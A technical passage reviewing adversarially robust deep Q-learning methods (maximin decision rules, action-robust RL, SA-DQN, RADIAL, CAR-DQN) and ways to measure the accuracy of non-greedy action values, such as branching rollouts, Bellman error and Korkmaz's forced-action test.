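| Attacked data, ordinary target | Maximin | −732 | −828 | −848 |
| Attacked data, maximin target | Greedy | −15 | 7.09 | −976 |
| Attacked data, maximin target | Maximin | −687 | −788 | −744 |

The maximin rule had a better worst case than the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds when the values came from the maximin target, and on 76.4% when they came from the ordinary target. The choice of target mattered less than the choice of rule. When both agents used the maximin rule, the one with the maximin target had the better worst case on 65.4% of seeds. Training on attacked data with an ordinary target and a greedy rule gave results close to those of standard training.

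The 89.6% figure measures only how often the maximin rule did better. Its worst-case mean of −744 is still very poor, and the rule made undisturbed play much worse. With the same values from the maximin target, switching from the greedy rule to the maximin rule lowered the median undisturbed score from about 7 to −788, and the mean from −15 to −687. On 268 of the 500 seeds, this agent's worst result came only from undisturbed play.

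Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Without an attacker, an average of 3.64 cells remained possible, and 69.7% of episodes reached the step limit. They suggest that an uncertainty of one cell is large for such a small grid, but did not test a larger one. Errors in the values of non-greedy actions could also have contributed. Running the maximin rule on exact values, which are easy to compute for 25 cells, would help separate the two explanations.

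The results also depend on whether the attacker can see the agent's belief. When attackers were trained for the maximin rule, the agent with the maximin target and rule averaged −159 if they could not see its belief and −435 if they could.

On a continuous version of the grid, the maximin rule worked much better. One attacker tried 32 altered observations at each step and chose the one that led the agent to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. Over ten seeds, this attack cut the standard agent's score from 4.08 to −20.75. The agent with the maximin target and rule scored 1.98 under the attack and 3.67 without it. On the five seeds where the researchers swapped the rules, the maximin rule raised the score under attack from −15.4 to 0.8 with one set of values and from −17.0 to 1.9 with the other. The maximin target brought no measurable benefit.

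A more common attack, designed only to weaken the network's preference for its greedy action, changed the standard agent's action in 28% of the states it visited but barely lowered its score, from 4.08 to 4.06. The agent could hardly have kept its score with so many actions changed unless most of the replacements were nearly as good, although Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak effect to how seldom the attack changed the action. The attacker that tried 32 observations was limited to the same perturbation radius, but it took the value of the replacement action into account.

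For CartPole with a limit of 500 steps, the researchers used networks from standard training and changed only the decision rule. The belief was a box of possible states calculated from the exact equations of motion. With ε = 0.05, the maximin rule kept a perfect score of 500 under both random noise and a simple search attack, while the greedy rule scored 291 and 300 respectively. CartPole has only two actions, so the standard networks' values for the non-greedy action must have been accurate enough for the maximin rule to compare the two.

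This protection had limits. Under the worst of nine constant errors in the pole sensors, the maximin rule averaged 429 over five seeds at ε = 0.05, and 140 over two seeds at ε = 0.1. It also took about 34 times as long per decision as the greedy rule, but still only about a millisecond.

The study gives good evidence that most of the protection in these tasks came from the decision rule. It did not compare individual learned values with true ones, so it cannot show whether the maximin target makes the values of non-greedy actions more accurate. The target also changes which states the agent visits during training, and this could explain some of the target's benefit on the small grid.

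### Learning to expect faulty actions

When a disturbance changes the action instead of the observation, the agent can plan for it by learning different values. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor define two versions of this problem in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the replacement version, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability ρ. In the mixture version, which suits continuous commands, the environment always executes (1 − ρ)a + ρb, where *a* is the agent's command and *b* is the adversary's. The agent always has a deterministic optimal policy in the replacement version, but it may need to randomize in the mixture version.

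The values in these problems account for the reward lost to future disturbances. For example, in the earlier state that repeats forever, with γ = 0.9, the adversary might execute C instead of the agent's action in 10% of steps.

| Action | Immediate reward | Ordinary value | Value with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| C | −7 | 2 | −5.2 |

As before, these faults reduce the value of the state from 10 to 2. Each action's value is its immediate reward plus 0.9 × 2. A tester who compared A's value of 2.8 with the undisturbed return of 10 would think it a large underestimate, but 2.8 is exactly right for an agent that expects faults.

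The faults lower all three values equally here, so the order stays the same. The order can change when actions lead to different states, as in the earlier cliff example, where faults make the detour worth more than the cliff path. Action values that correctly account for faults can therefore appear to rank actions wrongly when compared with Q\*.

The lowest value also affects every other estimate. If the estimate for C in the repeating state stays at −1.2, which is 4 too high, the estimated value of the state rises from 2 to about 4.1, and the estimates for A and B rise by about 1.9. In ordinary Q-learning, the same error would not change the estimates for A or B, because C would still not be the greedy action.

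An agent that plans for the worst action needs experience of it. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value. The agent chooses the action with the highest upper estimate, and a simulated adversary chooses the one with the lowest lower estimate, so the adversary tries uncertain actions that might be the worst. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the required accuracy is high, the data the algorithm needs grows at essentially the same rate as the theoretical minimum for ordinary problems.

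Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots in both versions of the problem. On most tasks, both versions did better than standard training, even without disturbances. The replacement version did worse at balancing an inverted pendulum, possibly because a strong adversary keeps the agent from ever solving the task.

When the same values were learned from data collected without the adversary, the mixture version kept most of its benefit, but the replacement version did not improve on standard training. One possible reason is that a replacement can be far from anything the agent would do itself, while a mixture stays close to the agent's own command.

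*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) considers a disturbance δ that changes each part of a continuous command by at most ε. Its training target is

$$r+\gamma\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)$$

Here *a′* is the command the policy would give in the next state. Only the values of commands within ε of *a′* affect the target. For a fixed policy, repeating the exact update always converges, unlike Sun and Zheng's maximin update.

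The method trains Q_adv alongside an ordinary value function and uses both to improve the policy. It keeps the two separate, so the ordinary values predict returns without disturbances and Q_adv predicts returns under the worst allowed disturbances. A fair test of their accuracy has to compare each with returns from the matching conditions.

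## How the accuracy of non-greedy values is measured

The most direct way to check the value of a non-greedy action is to make the agent take it and record the return. A branching rollout does this for each available action from the same saved state, so the returns differ only because of the action and chance.

### Branching rollouts step by step

For a deep Q-network, the procedure is:

1. Let the trained agent play normally and save a sample of the states it passes through.
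2. In each saved state, record the network's value for every action.
3. Restore the state, execute one action, and let the agent take its greedy action at every later step.
4. Add up the rewards, with the same discounting and rescaling as in training.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every action, several times each if there is any randomness, and average the returns.
6. Subtract each average return from the network's value for that action.

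The result is the value error for this agent's own policy. The rollouts have to follow the rules the agent trained under. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that some Atari agents train on episodes that end when the player loses a life, while others play until the game is over. If a network was trained on single lives, its values don't include rewards after a lost life, so its rollouts should also end when a life is lost.

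The saved state must include everything that affects the future. For an Atari agent, this means the simulator's memory, the last four frames and any internal memory the agent has. With sticky actions, it also includes the last action executed, because the game may repeat it. Some simulators have hidden variables that the experimenter can only guess from past observations. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) warns that choosing a guess by how well it reproduces the observations can fail badly when the rollouts are run in the most natural way.

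In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) used saved states to measure how much discounted reward Atari agents lose when random actions replace their own for 1 to 32 steps. They stopped each run once later rewards had little weight. If differences in reward are spread evenly over time, stopping after *h* steps misses a share γ^h of the total difference. At γ = 0.99, this share falls below 1% after 459 steps. Stopping much sooner and adding the network's own estimate of the remaining reward would bring the network's errors into the test.

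Measured accuracy also depends on which states are sampled. In Pong, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, so a random sample consists mostly of states where every action is about equally good. Grushin and colleagues drew half their states at random and chose the other half to cover the full range of the agent's estimates of how much its choice of action mattered. For a deep Q-network, this estimate was the difference between its highest and lowest action values. The second half contains more of the serious errors, but averages over it do not represent normal play.

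*What Makes a Good Move?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique in training models to play browser games from screenshots. Its method, LightAct, saved up to 1,024 positions from the tile puzzle 2048. In each position, it tried all four moves, let a frozen copy of the untrained model choose up to nine more, and averaged the points gained over four runs per move. This takes at most 163,840 decisions. In one position, sliding the tiles left or right gained 24 points immediately, but after ten decisions the average gain was 144 points for right and 67 for left.

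Yang and colleagues chose their settings to produce a training signal, and those settings would not suit a check of a deep Q-network's accuracy. They didn't discount the gains, and at γ = 0.99 the first ten steps carry less than 10% of the total weight in the discounted return. They also rescaled the gains in each position so that the best move got 1 and the worst 0, which would stretch chance differences to fill that range even if all four moves were equally good.

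### How many runs are needed

Suppose the return from an action has a standard deviation of 5. The experimenter wants to know the difference between two actions with a standard error of 0.02, which is half the average learned gap in Seaquest. With *n* independent runs per action, the standard error of the difference is 5√(2/n), so

$$n=\frac{2\times 5^2}{0.02^2}=125{,}000$$

At 459 steps per run, comparing 18 actions in a single state would take about a billion decisions.

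Grushin and colleagues accepted much less precision. They repeated the runs from each state at least ten times and stopped once the 95% margin of error was 0.2 or less. The work still took about a week on one desktop computer for two games, two agents per game and 1,000 episodes for each combination. Cutting the margin to 0.04 (a standard error of about 0.02) would require 25 times as many runs in a noisy state.

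Their stopping rule can also end the runs too early. If an action loses a point in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that ten runs show no loss. The measured variation is then zero, so the rule stops the runs with an estimated loss of zero.

Much of the noise comes from random events that don't depend on the action. An experimenter can remove some of it by using the same random numbers for every action, so that each is tested under the same events. If the paired returns have a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

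| Correlation between paired returns | Runs per action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 125,000 |
| 0.9 | 12,500 |
| 0.99 | 1,250 |

The correlation is likely to be high if the runs soon return to similar states, and low if the forced action changes the course of the game. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in training, using a learned model to predict what another action would have earned under the same randomness. This helps separate the effect of an action from luck.

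In a deterministic simulator, one run per action is enough to measure its return. Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari simulator is fully deterministic, so a greedy agent with no randomness gets the same return every time. They introduced sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action, partly because some programs scored well by memorizing a sequence of moves. An agent trained with sticky actions learns values that average over these repeats. Turning the repeats off during measurement makes one run per action enough, but the measured return then differs slightly from the one the agent learned to estimate.

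An agent can behave randomly even in a deterministic game. One of the agents that Grushin and colleagues tested added noise to its action values, but they measured its undisturbed return from a single run, so that baseline was not exact.

An experimenter who needs only an average over states can use a few runs in each of many states. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) did this for simulated robots that have to reach a goal. Singh restored 102 states from a maze task called PointMaze, ran each selected action five times and used the same random numbers across actions. The 95% margins on the average differences were about 0.005, on a scale where the largest possible return is 1. The same data would give only a rough idea of the best action in any one state.

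### What to compute from the returns

Several measures are useful for summarizing the results, and they can disagree. The table applies them to networks X and Y from the earlier example, where the true values of actions A, B and C are 10, 9.8 and 2. Network Z has learned values of 9.85, 9.95 and 2, so it ranks B just above A. Each agent is assumed to play perfectly after this state.

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
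|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (bias) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the errors (spread) | 0.08 | 6.1 | 0.12 |
| Correctly ordered pairs | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| True loss from taking a2 instead of the greedy action | 0.2 | 8 | −0.2 |

**Bias.** Y has almost no bias overall because its value is 7.6 too high for a2 and 7.3 too low for aw, and these errors cancel. Computing the bias separately for each rank reveals both errors. However, sorting actions by their estimates tends to put overestimates near the top and underestimates near the bottom, so this pattern alone doesn't mean that training treats low-ranked actions differently.

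Noise in the rollouts inflates the observed spread of the errors. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, an average over 25 rollouts has a standard error of 1. An observed spread of 1.2 would then correspond to a true spread of √(1.2² − 1²), or about 0.66.

**Ordering.** Pairwise accuracy is the share of action pairs that the network ranks in the same order as their true values. It can also be limited to particular comparisons. *RankQ* (2026), for example, compares successful actions with four types of worse ones. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and the τ_b version corrects for ties. When there are no ties, Kendall's correlation carries the same information as pairwise accuracy over all pairs.

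Neither measure distinguishes Y from Z, although Y's mistake is far more serious. Both also need precise estimates of the returns. Suppose the expected returns of two actions differ by 0.04, and the experimenter averages 100 independent runs of each action, where the return of a single run has a standard deviation of 5. The averages come out in the right order only about 52% of the time, so even a perfect network would score little better than chance. A fair count should leave out pairs whose difference is small compared with the noise.

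The true loss from taking a2 is the average return after the greedy action minus the average return after a2. It is negative for Z because Z's second choice is better than its first. This measure is unbiased if the experimenter ranks the actions by the network's values before running the rollouts. Comparing a2 with whichever action did best in the rollouts would exaggerate the loss, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually too high.

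Singh's study shows how far ordering and loss can diverge. In PointMaze, networks scored 64 candidate actions to pick the best one. One network learned action values by bootstrapping, while another learned only to recognize which goals the robot was likely to reach. Singh compared their rankings with those of three separately trained value networks, which served as the reference. The comparison used only the 688 of 1,500 situations where the differences between the actions' reference values clearly exceeded the disagreement among the reference networks. A normalized regret of 0 means choosing the action that the reference ranks best, and 1 means doing no better than the average candidate.

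| Network | Kendall's rank correlation | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned action values | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Learned to recognize reachable goals | 0.41 | 0.66 |

When Singh executed the chosen actions once and let the same policy finish every run, the average returns differed by 0.005, which was not distinguishable from zero. One poor move in a maze presumably reduces the return only slightly if a competent policy takes over. The difference in ordering may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the reference networks learned in much the same way as the network whose ordering best matched theirs. But in a simpler problem with exactly known values, the network that learned action values also chose far better actions.

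Learned values are a poor substitute for measured losses. Grushin and colleagues found only a weak, noisy relationship between an agent's estimate of how much its choice mattered and the reward it lost when they replaced its actions. Part of the mismatch comes from the study's design, because the estimate was the difference in value between the agent's highest- and lowest-ranked actions, while the measured loss came from random actions. The researchers did not force the agent to take its lowest-ranked action because that action might not actually be bad, in which case the test would understate the danger.

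### Why a small Bellman error is not enough

Rollouts are expensive, so it is natural to look for a check that uses only recorded transitions. The usual candidate is the Bellman error, the difference between an estimate and its one-step target:

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here *a′* is the action the agent's policy takes in the next state. If the Bellman error is zero for every action in every state, all the values are correct. But *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that values can be very inaccurate when the error is small, or when it is zero only on limited data.

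The reason is that value errors on the two sides can cancel. Writing Δ for the value error,

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

If every value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 everywhere. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1, at random, the average absolute Bellman error is also 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an average absolute Bellman error of 1, measured over the states and actions the policy visits, can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

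An error of 100 in every value would not change the ranking of the actions, but cancellation can also hide errors that do change it. Suppose B is worth 5, C is worth 8, and the greedy action is worth 12. If the network overestimates B and every value in the part of the game B leads to by 5, it values B at 10 and ranks it above C. B's Bellman error is still only 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05, and the errors throughout that part of the game are equally small.

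Missing data cause a separate problem, because the Bellman error can be zero even when the values are wrong. In one of Fujimoto and colleagues' examples, every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The data contain a single transition from one state to another. A network that assigns a value of 99 to the first state and 100 to the second has a Bellman error of zero on these data at γ = 0.99. The recorded experience of a deep Q-network contains few non-greedy actions, so the average Bellman error over this experience is weak evidence of how accurate their values are.

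Fujimoto and colleagues also compared two ways of learning the value of a fixed policy for simulated robots. One minimizes the Bellman error directly, and the other repeatedly fits the network to targets that stay fixed for a while, as a deep Q-network does. The table gives results for data from a slightly randomized version of the policy, with the value error as a share of the average true value.

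| Task | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Direct minimization | 2.02 | 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah | Repeated fitting | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Walker2d | Direct minimization | 2.10 | 0.37 |
| Walker2d | Repeated fitting | 88.75 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid | Direct minimization | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Humanoid | Repeated fitting | 137.83 | 0.03 |

The method with the smaller Bellman error had the larger value error on all three tasks, so Bellman error was a misleading way to choose between the methods. It is more useful for tracking a single method. When Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated each method separately on data from the policy itself, the two errors were strongly correlated.

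Saved states make the Bellman error more useful for non-greedy actions. An experimenter can restore a state, force each action in turn for one step and compute its Bellman error from the result. This supplies the missing transitions with a tiny fraction of the computation that full rollouts need. By the equation above, the value error is the Bellman error plus γ times the error in the next state's greedy value. The method can therefore find actions whose values are inconsistent with the reward and the next state's value, but it misses errors carried over from the next state's value. Such errors may be common after a poor action, which can lead to states the agent rarely visits.

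### The forced-action test

Unlike branching rollouts, the forced-action test does not require saved states. The experimenter only needs to be able to override the agent's choices during ordinary play. Korkmaz introduced the test in 2021, averaging the results over ten episodes, and defined it more formally in 2026.

The experimenter chooses a rank *i* and a fraction Ω between 0 and 1. In a randomly selected fraction Ω of the states in an episode, the agent has to take its *i*-th ranked action. It takes its greedy action in all the others. The performance drop is

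$$P_i(\Omega)=\frac{\text{Score}_{\text{base}}-\text{Score}_i(\Omega)}{\text{Score}_{\text{base}}-\text{Score}_{\min}}$$

Score_base is the agent's undisturbed score, Score_i(Ω) is its score with the forced actions, and Score_min is the lowest score the game allows. For example, if an agent normally scores 1,000, the minimum is 0, and forcing a2 reduces the score to 700, the drop is 0.3. Repeating the test for many values of Ω gives a performance drop curve, and the area under this curve summarizes the results in one number.

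To compare two curves F and G, Korkmaz defines τ-domination. F τ-dominates G if

$$\int_0^1\big[F(\Omega)-G(\Omega)\big]\,d\Omega>\tau$$

If two curves have areas of 0.45 and 0.30, the first τ-dominates the second for any τ below 0.15. Only the difference in area counts, so the dominating curve may lie below the other over part of the range. The definition does not set a value for τ, which should at least exceed the sampling error. Standard errors over episodes cover random variation between games but not variation between separately trained networks, and a comparison of training methods needs to account for both.

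Korkmaz uses the curves to compare actions within one agent and to compare agents with each other. Within one agent, the drops should increase with rank, so forcing aw should cause a larger drop than forcing a2. Between agents, Korkmaz takes a larger drop for a2 after robust training as evidence that the robustly trained network values non-greedy actions less accurately. The comparison within one agent is much easier to defend.

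### What a larger drop means

The test uses the network's values only to rank the actions. Adding 5 to every value, or doubling the learned gap, would leave the curve unchanged. The test therefore cannot measure bias or spread, and a small drop for a2 does not mean that a2's value is accurate.

The return can also drop sharply when the agent's value for a2 is accurate, because a2 may truly be much worse than the best action. For example, two Pong agents could both have exact values for every action. One keeps its paddle near the middle, where its best two actions are worth 10 and 9.8. The other waits until the last moment to move, when its best two actions are worth 10 and 6. The second agent loses far more when forced to take a2 because the true gap between its two best actions is larger.

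Two agents playing the same game can visit different states and can differ in how well they recover from a bad move. Robust training could change both of these things without making any value less accurate. If the agents started from the same states and recovered equally well, a larger loss from taking a2, the second-ranked action, would be better evidence of an ordering error. If both also ranked the best action first, the agent with the larger loss must have ranked a worse action second than the other agent did in at least some states.

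Normalization does not remove these differences, although Korkmaz argues that it makes the curves comparable by measuring each agent against its own undisturbed score on a scale from 0 to 1. If two agents normally score 1,000 and 500, the minimum score is 0, and forcing a2 lowers each score by 100 points, their normalized drops are 0.1 and 0.2. The weaker agent appears to have the worse second choice, although both lose the same number of points. Episode length also affects the drop. At Ω = 0.1, an agent whose games last 2,000 decisions takes 200 forced actions, compared with 50 for an agent whose games last 500. The drop can also be negative if the forced action is better than the greedy one.

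### Forcing many actions changes the question

An action value is the return expected if the agent takes that action and then acts greedily. With γ = 0.99, this return depends mostly on rewards over roughly the next 100 steps. The chance that none of the next 100 actions is forced is 37% at Ω = 0.01 and about 1 in 38,000 at Ω = 0.1. At Ω = 1, the agent never takes its greedy action, so the result describes a different policy.

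Only the far left of the curve matches the definition of an action value. If an episode lasts about *T* decisions and forcing the *i*-th action once costs ℓ_i points on average, then for very small Ω

$$P_i(\Omega)\approx\frac{\Omega\,T\,\ell_i}{\text{Score}_{\text{base}}-\text{Score}_{\min}}$$

Small drops are hard to measure, however. Suppose an agent's score averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and the minimum score is 0. Measuring a drop of 0.01, or 10 points, with a standard error of 5 takes about 400 episodes, even if the undisturbed average is known exactly. Larger fractions give clearer results from fewer episodes, but those results are harder to interpret.

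Repeated forcing can reverse the order of the curves even when every value is exact. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each end. The right end is worth 10 and the left end 5, and reaching either one finishes the episode. The values assume that the agent heads for the right end after its first action, so at γ = 0.99 moving right is worth 9.61, waiting 9.51 and moving left 9.41. Waiting is therefore a2 and moving left is aw, and this order holds throughout the corridor. But an agent that always waits scores 0 when time runs out, while one that always moves left scores 5. At Ω = 1, the drop is therefore 1 for a2 and 0.5 for aw.

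Forced actions can also affect play after they end. Grushin and colleagues found that one of their Pong agents, which used a method based on deep Q-networks, sometimes became "confused" after a series of random actions. It could lose a second point after the forcing had stopped, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. The points lost then reflect both the values of the forced actions and how badly the agent plays in unfamiliar states.

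Korkmaz also describes a version in which the agent takes its *i*-th action only once, in a random state, and its greedy action everywhere else. The drops should satisfy 0 = P₁ ≤ P₂ ≤ … for all available actions. This amounts to a branching rollout that records the game score instead of the discounted return.

In this version, a reversal within one agent is strong evidence of an ordering error, because the game, the policy and the normalization are the same for every rank. If forcing aw once lowers the score less on average than forcing a2 in the same states, then aw must be better than a2 in at least some of those states, and the network has ranked them wrongly there. The main qualification is that the score is undiscounted, while the values are discounted. An ordering error also shows up only if it is large or common enough to affect the average, so score drops in the right order do not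 rule out errors in individual states. Testing only a2 and aw also leaves 15 ranks unexamined in a game with 18 actions.

When actions are forced repeatedly, a reversal is still informative if it appears at small values of Ω. If it appears only near Ω = 1, repetition could explain it, as in the corridor example. Korkmaz reports a case where aw reduced performance less than a2 did over the whole tested range, which is harder to explain by repetition alone.

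### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Is the value of an action correct for this agent? | Branching rollouts with the training rewards and discount, reporting bias and spread by rank |
| Does the network rank its non-greedy actions correctly? | Pairwise accuracy or Kendall's rank correlation, using only pairs whose returns clearly differ |
| What does a one-step fault cost? | The true loss from forcing the replacement action once |
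| Which of two agents has the better second choice? | Rollouts from the same states, with the same policy finishing every run |
| How does an agent cope with frequent faults? | The forced-action curve at the expected fault rate, along with the raw scores |
| Is one training method making progress? | The Bellman error on the agent's own recent play, with occasional rollouts as a check |

When computing time is limited, it is probably best to start with one or two runs per action in many states, using shared random numbers. This is enough to estimate the average loss at each rank and to find states where the choice of action seems to matter. The remaining runs can then be new repeats in those states, so that lucky results from the search do not carry over into the final estimates.

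## How robust training reshapes action values

Robust training alters Q-learning so that the greedy action stays the same under small observation perturbations. Most methods do this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Korkmaz argues that the changed losses of three methods, SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN, damage the values of the non-greedy actions. These three losses affect the action values in quite different ways.

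### SA-DQN enforces a fixed lead

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a bound on the value lost to an attack, which is at most 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. For a deep Q-network, that change is 0 if the greedy action stays the same and 1 if it doesn't. When an action changes and γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,802 times the largest reward, but no attack can lower the return by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only if no action ever changes, and the method built on it treats all changes of action alike, even those that lose little value.

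SA-DQN adds this penalty to the usual loss for each state in the training batch:

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\right\}$$

Here a\* is the greedy action at the true observation. The algorithm searches within the perturbation radius for the observation where another action's value most exceeds that of a\*, or comes closest to it if none exceeds it. A training step then raises the value of a\* at that observation and lowers the value of that other action. The values of the remaining actions change only because they share network layers with these two. Once the value of a\* exceeds that of every other action by at least *c* everywhere within the radius, the penalty has no further effect.

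Zhang and colleagues call *c* "a small positive constant", but Oikarinen and colleagues (2020) write in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that SA-DQN requires a lead of 1. That is a large lead for an Atari agent, whose training rewards never exceed 1.

Suppose three actions are truly worth 10, 9.8 and 9.5, and a network has learned these values exactly, with outputs that don't respond to small perturbations. Such perturbations can't change its greedy action, but that action leads by only 0.2, so the penalty still acts to widen the lead. If only the lower values move, the second action's value first falls to 9.5, and then the second and third fall together to 9, so the network no longer distinguishes them.

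The penalty can also reverse the order of two actions. Suppose the true values are 10, 9 and 8, and a perturbation can raise the second action by 2 relative to the greedy one, but the third by only 0.2. Their worst-case values are then 11 and 8.2. If training requires the greedy action to lead by 1, it must lower the second action's worst-case value to 9. If the network stays equally sensitive to perturbations, the second action's unperturbed value falls to 7, below the third action's 8.

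Ordinary Q-learning would correct such an error if the agent took the action often enough, but its loss corrects only the value of the action taken, so it seldom corrects actions the agent rarely takes. The penalty applies in every sampled state, whichever action the agent took there.

### RADIAL ties the margin to the learned values

Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL to avoid the fixed lead. For an action *a* that the agent took, the extra loss is a sum over the other actions *y*:

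$$\sum_y D_y\cdot\max\left(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\right),\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

The overlined and underlined terms are guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs within the perturbation radius. The loss is zero if the lower bound for *a* exceeds the upper bound for every lower-valued action by at least half the difference between the two actions' values. Multiplying by D_y gives little weight to overlaps between actions with nearly equal values.

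Suppose two actions have learned values of 10 and 9.8, and the required margin is 0.1. If a perturbation can move each output by 0.05, the first action's lower bound is 9.95 and the second's upper bound is 9.85, so the loss is zero without any change to the values. If each output can move by 0.3, these bounds become 9.7 and 10.1, which overlap by 0.4. Adding the margin gives 0.5, and multiplying by the 0.2 gap between the learned values gives a loss of 0.1. A third action with a value of 2 would add nothing to the loss, since its upper bound of 2.3 is far below 9.7.

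Training can remove that loss of 0.1 either by making the network less sensitive, which leaves the values unchanged, or by moving the values apart. Oikarinen and colleagues hold D_y constant when they compute the gradient, so training cannot lower the loss by making the two values equal. It can still shift the bounds by shifting the values. If each output can move by *w*, the loss disappears once the learned gap reaches 4*w*. Oikarinen and colleagues' claim that the formulation does not bias the values is therefore too strong, but RADIAL, unlike SA-DQN, can reach zero loss with accurate values however small the true gap is.

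The size of the margin greatly affects performance. On the Atari game RoadRunner, the undisturbed score was 20,385 with a margin of a quarter of the difference, 44,495 with half and 4,870 with three quarters. Oikarinen and colleagues think the strictest margin made the policy collapse into a simpler one.

They also tried a loss that keeps the output for each untaken action close to its current value. That version performed worse, scoring 21.75 on Freeway, compared with 33.2 for the version above.

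### CAR-DQN trains on the worst nearby observation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, do not compare actions in the loss at all. Their method, CAR-DQN, which Korkmaz calls ORP for "optimal robust policy", minimizes

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\max_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_b Q(s_i',b;\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|$$

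The algorithm keeps the ordinary target but measures the error at the nearby observation where it is largest. If the target is 10 and the estimate ranges from 9.6 to 10.3 within the radius, the error is 0.4, and training raises the estimate at the observation where it is 9.6. The weights α give more influence to the transitions with the largest errors. At the default setting, a batch of two transitions with errors of 2 and 0.5 would get weights of 82% and 18%.

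The reason to use the largest error is that a small average error can hide many weak points. For example, if states lie along a line from 0 to 1, a network might pick the wrong action only in slivers 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.01 apart. It would be wrong in 1% of states, but an attacker who can shift the observation by 0.005 could reach a sliver from anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every average measure of value error, and that a small enough bound on the largest error rules them out in the same problem.

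CAR-DQN trains each action-value estimate to stay close to its target when the input changes slightly, with no built-in tendency to raise or lower the estimate. But its loss includes only the action the agent took, so it does little for the actions with the least data. Keeping an estimate close to a bad target also does not make it accurate.

### Korkmaz's example, step by step

Korkmaz's main theorem states that, with SA-DQN's penalty, there is a problem in which weights that overestimate the best action's value and reverse the order of the other two actions have a lower total loss than the weights that reproduce the true values. The proof uses general constants, and the numbers below are one choice that meets its conditions.

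In this example, there are two states, and each of the three actions (left, right and wait) leads from one to the other. Left is best in state 1, right is best in state 2, and waiting is second best in both. The best action gives a reward of 0.1, waiting gives −0.80 and the worst action gives −0.81. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the best action gives a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The value of waiting is therefore −0.80 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.10 (Korkmaz's δ), and the value of the worst action is 0.09 (η).

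The network receives state 1 as the three numbers (1, 0.09, 0.10) and state 2 as (0.09, 1, 0.10). With the true weights, these numbers are the values of left, right and waiting, in that order. The altered weights multiply the first two values by 1.1 and the third by 0.9, which corresponds to λ = 0.1. The table shows state 1, and state 2 is the same with left and right swapped.

| Action | True value | Altered value | New target | Target minus value |
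|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1.1 | 0.10 + 0.99 = 1.09 | −0.01 |
| Right | 0.09 | 0.099 | −0.81 + 0.99 = 0.18 | 0.081 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.80 + 0.99 = 0.19 | 0.10 |

The 0.99 in each target is 0.9 times the next state's highest value, which is now 1.1. Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, averages the squared errors over all six state-action pairs. The average is (0.0001 + 0.006561 + 0.01)/3 = 0.0056 for the altered weights and 0 for the true ones.

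The penalty is minus the greedy action's lead over the next-best action at the worst observation within Euclidean distance ε = 0.1. With the true weights, waiting is the second-best action, with a value 0.90 below the greedy action's. The worst perturbation lowers the observation's first number and raises its third by 0.0707 each, which cuts the lead to 0.7586. With the altered weights, left leads right by 1.001, and the worst perturbation cuts this by 0.1 × 1.1 × √2 = 0.1556, to 0.8454. Left's worst-case lead over waiting is larger, at 0.8679, so the penalty now depends on the lead over right.

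Summed over the two states, the penalty falls from −1.517 with the original weights to −1.691 with the altered weights. With the error term included, the total still falls, from −1.517 to −1.685, as the theorem requires.

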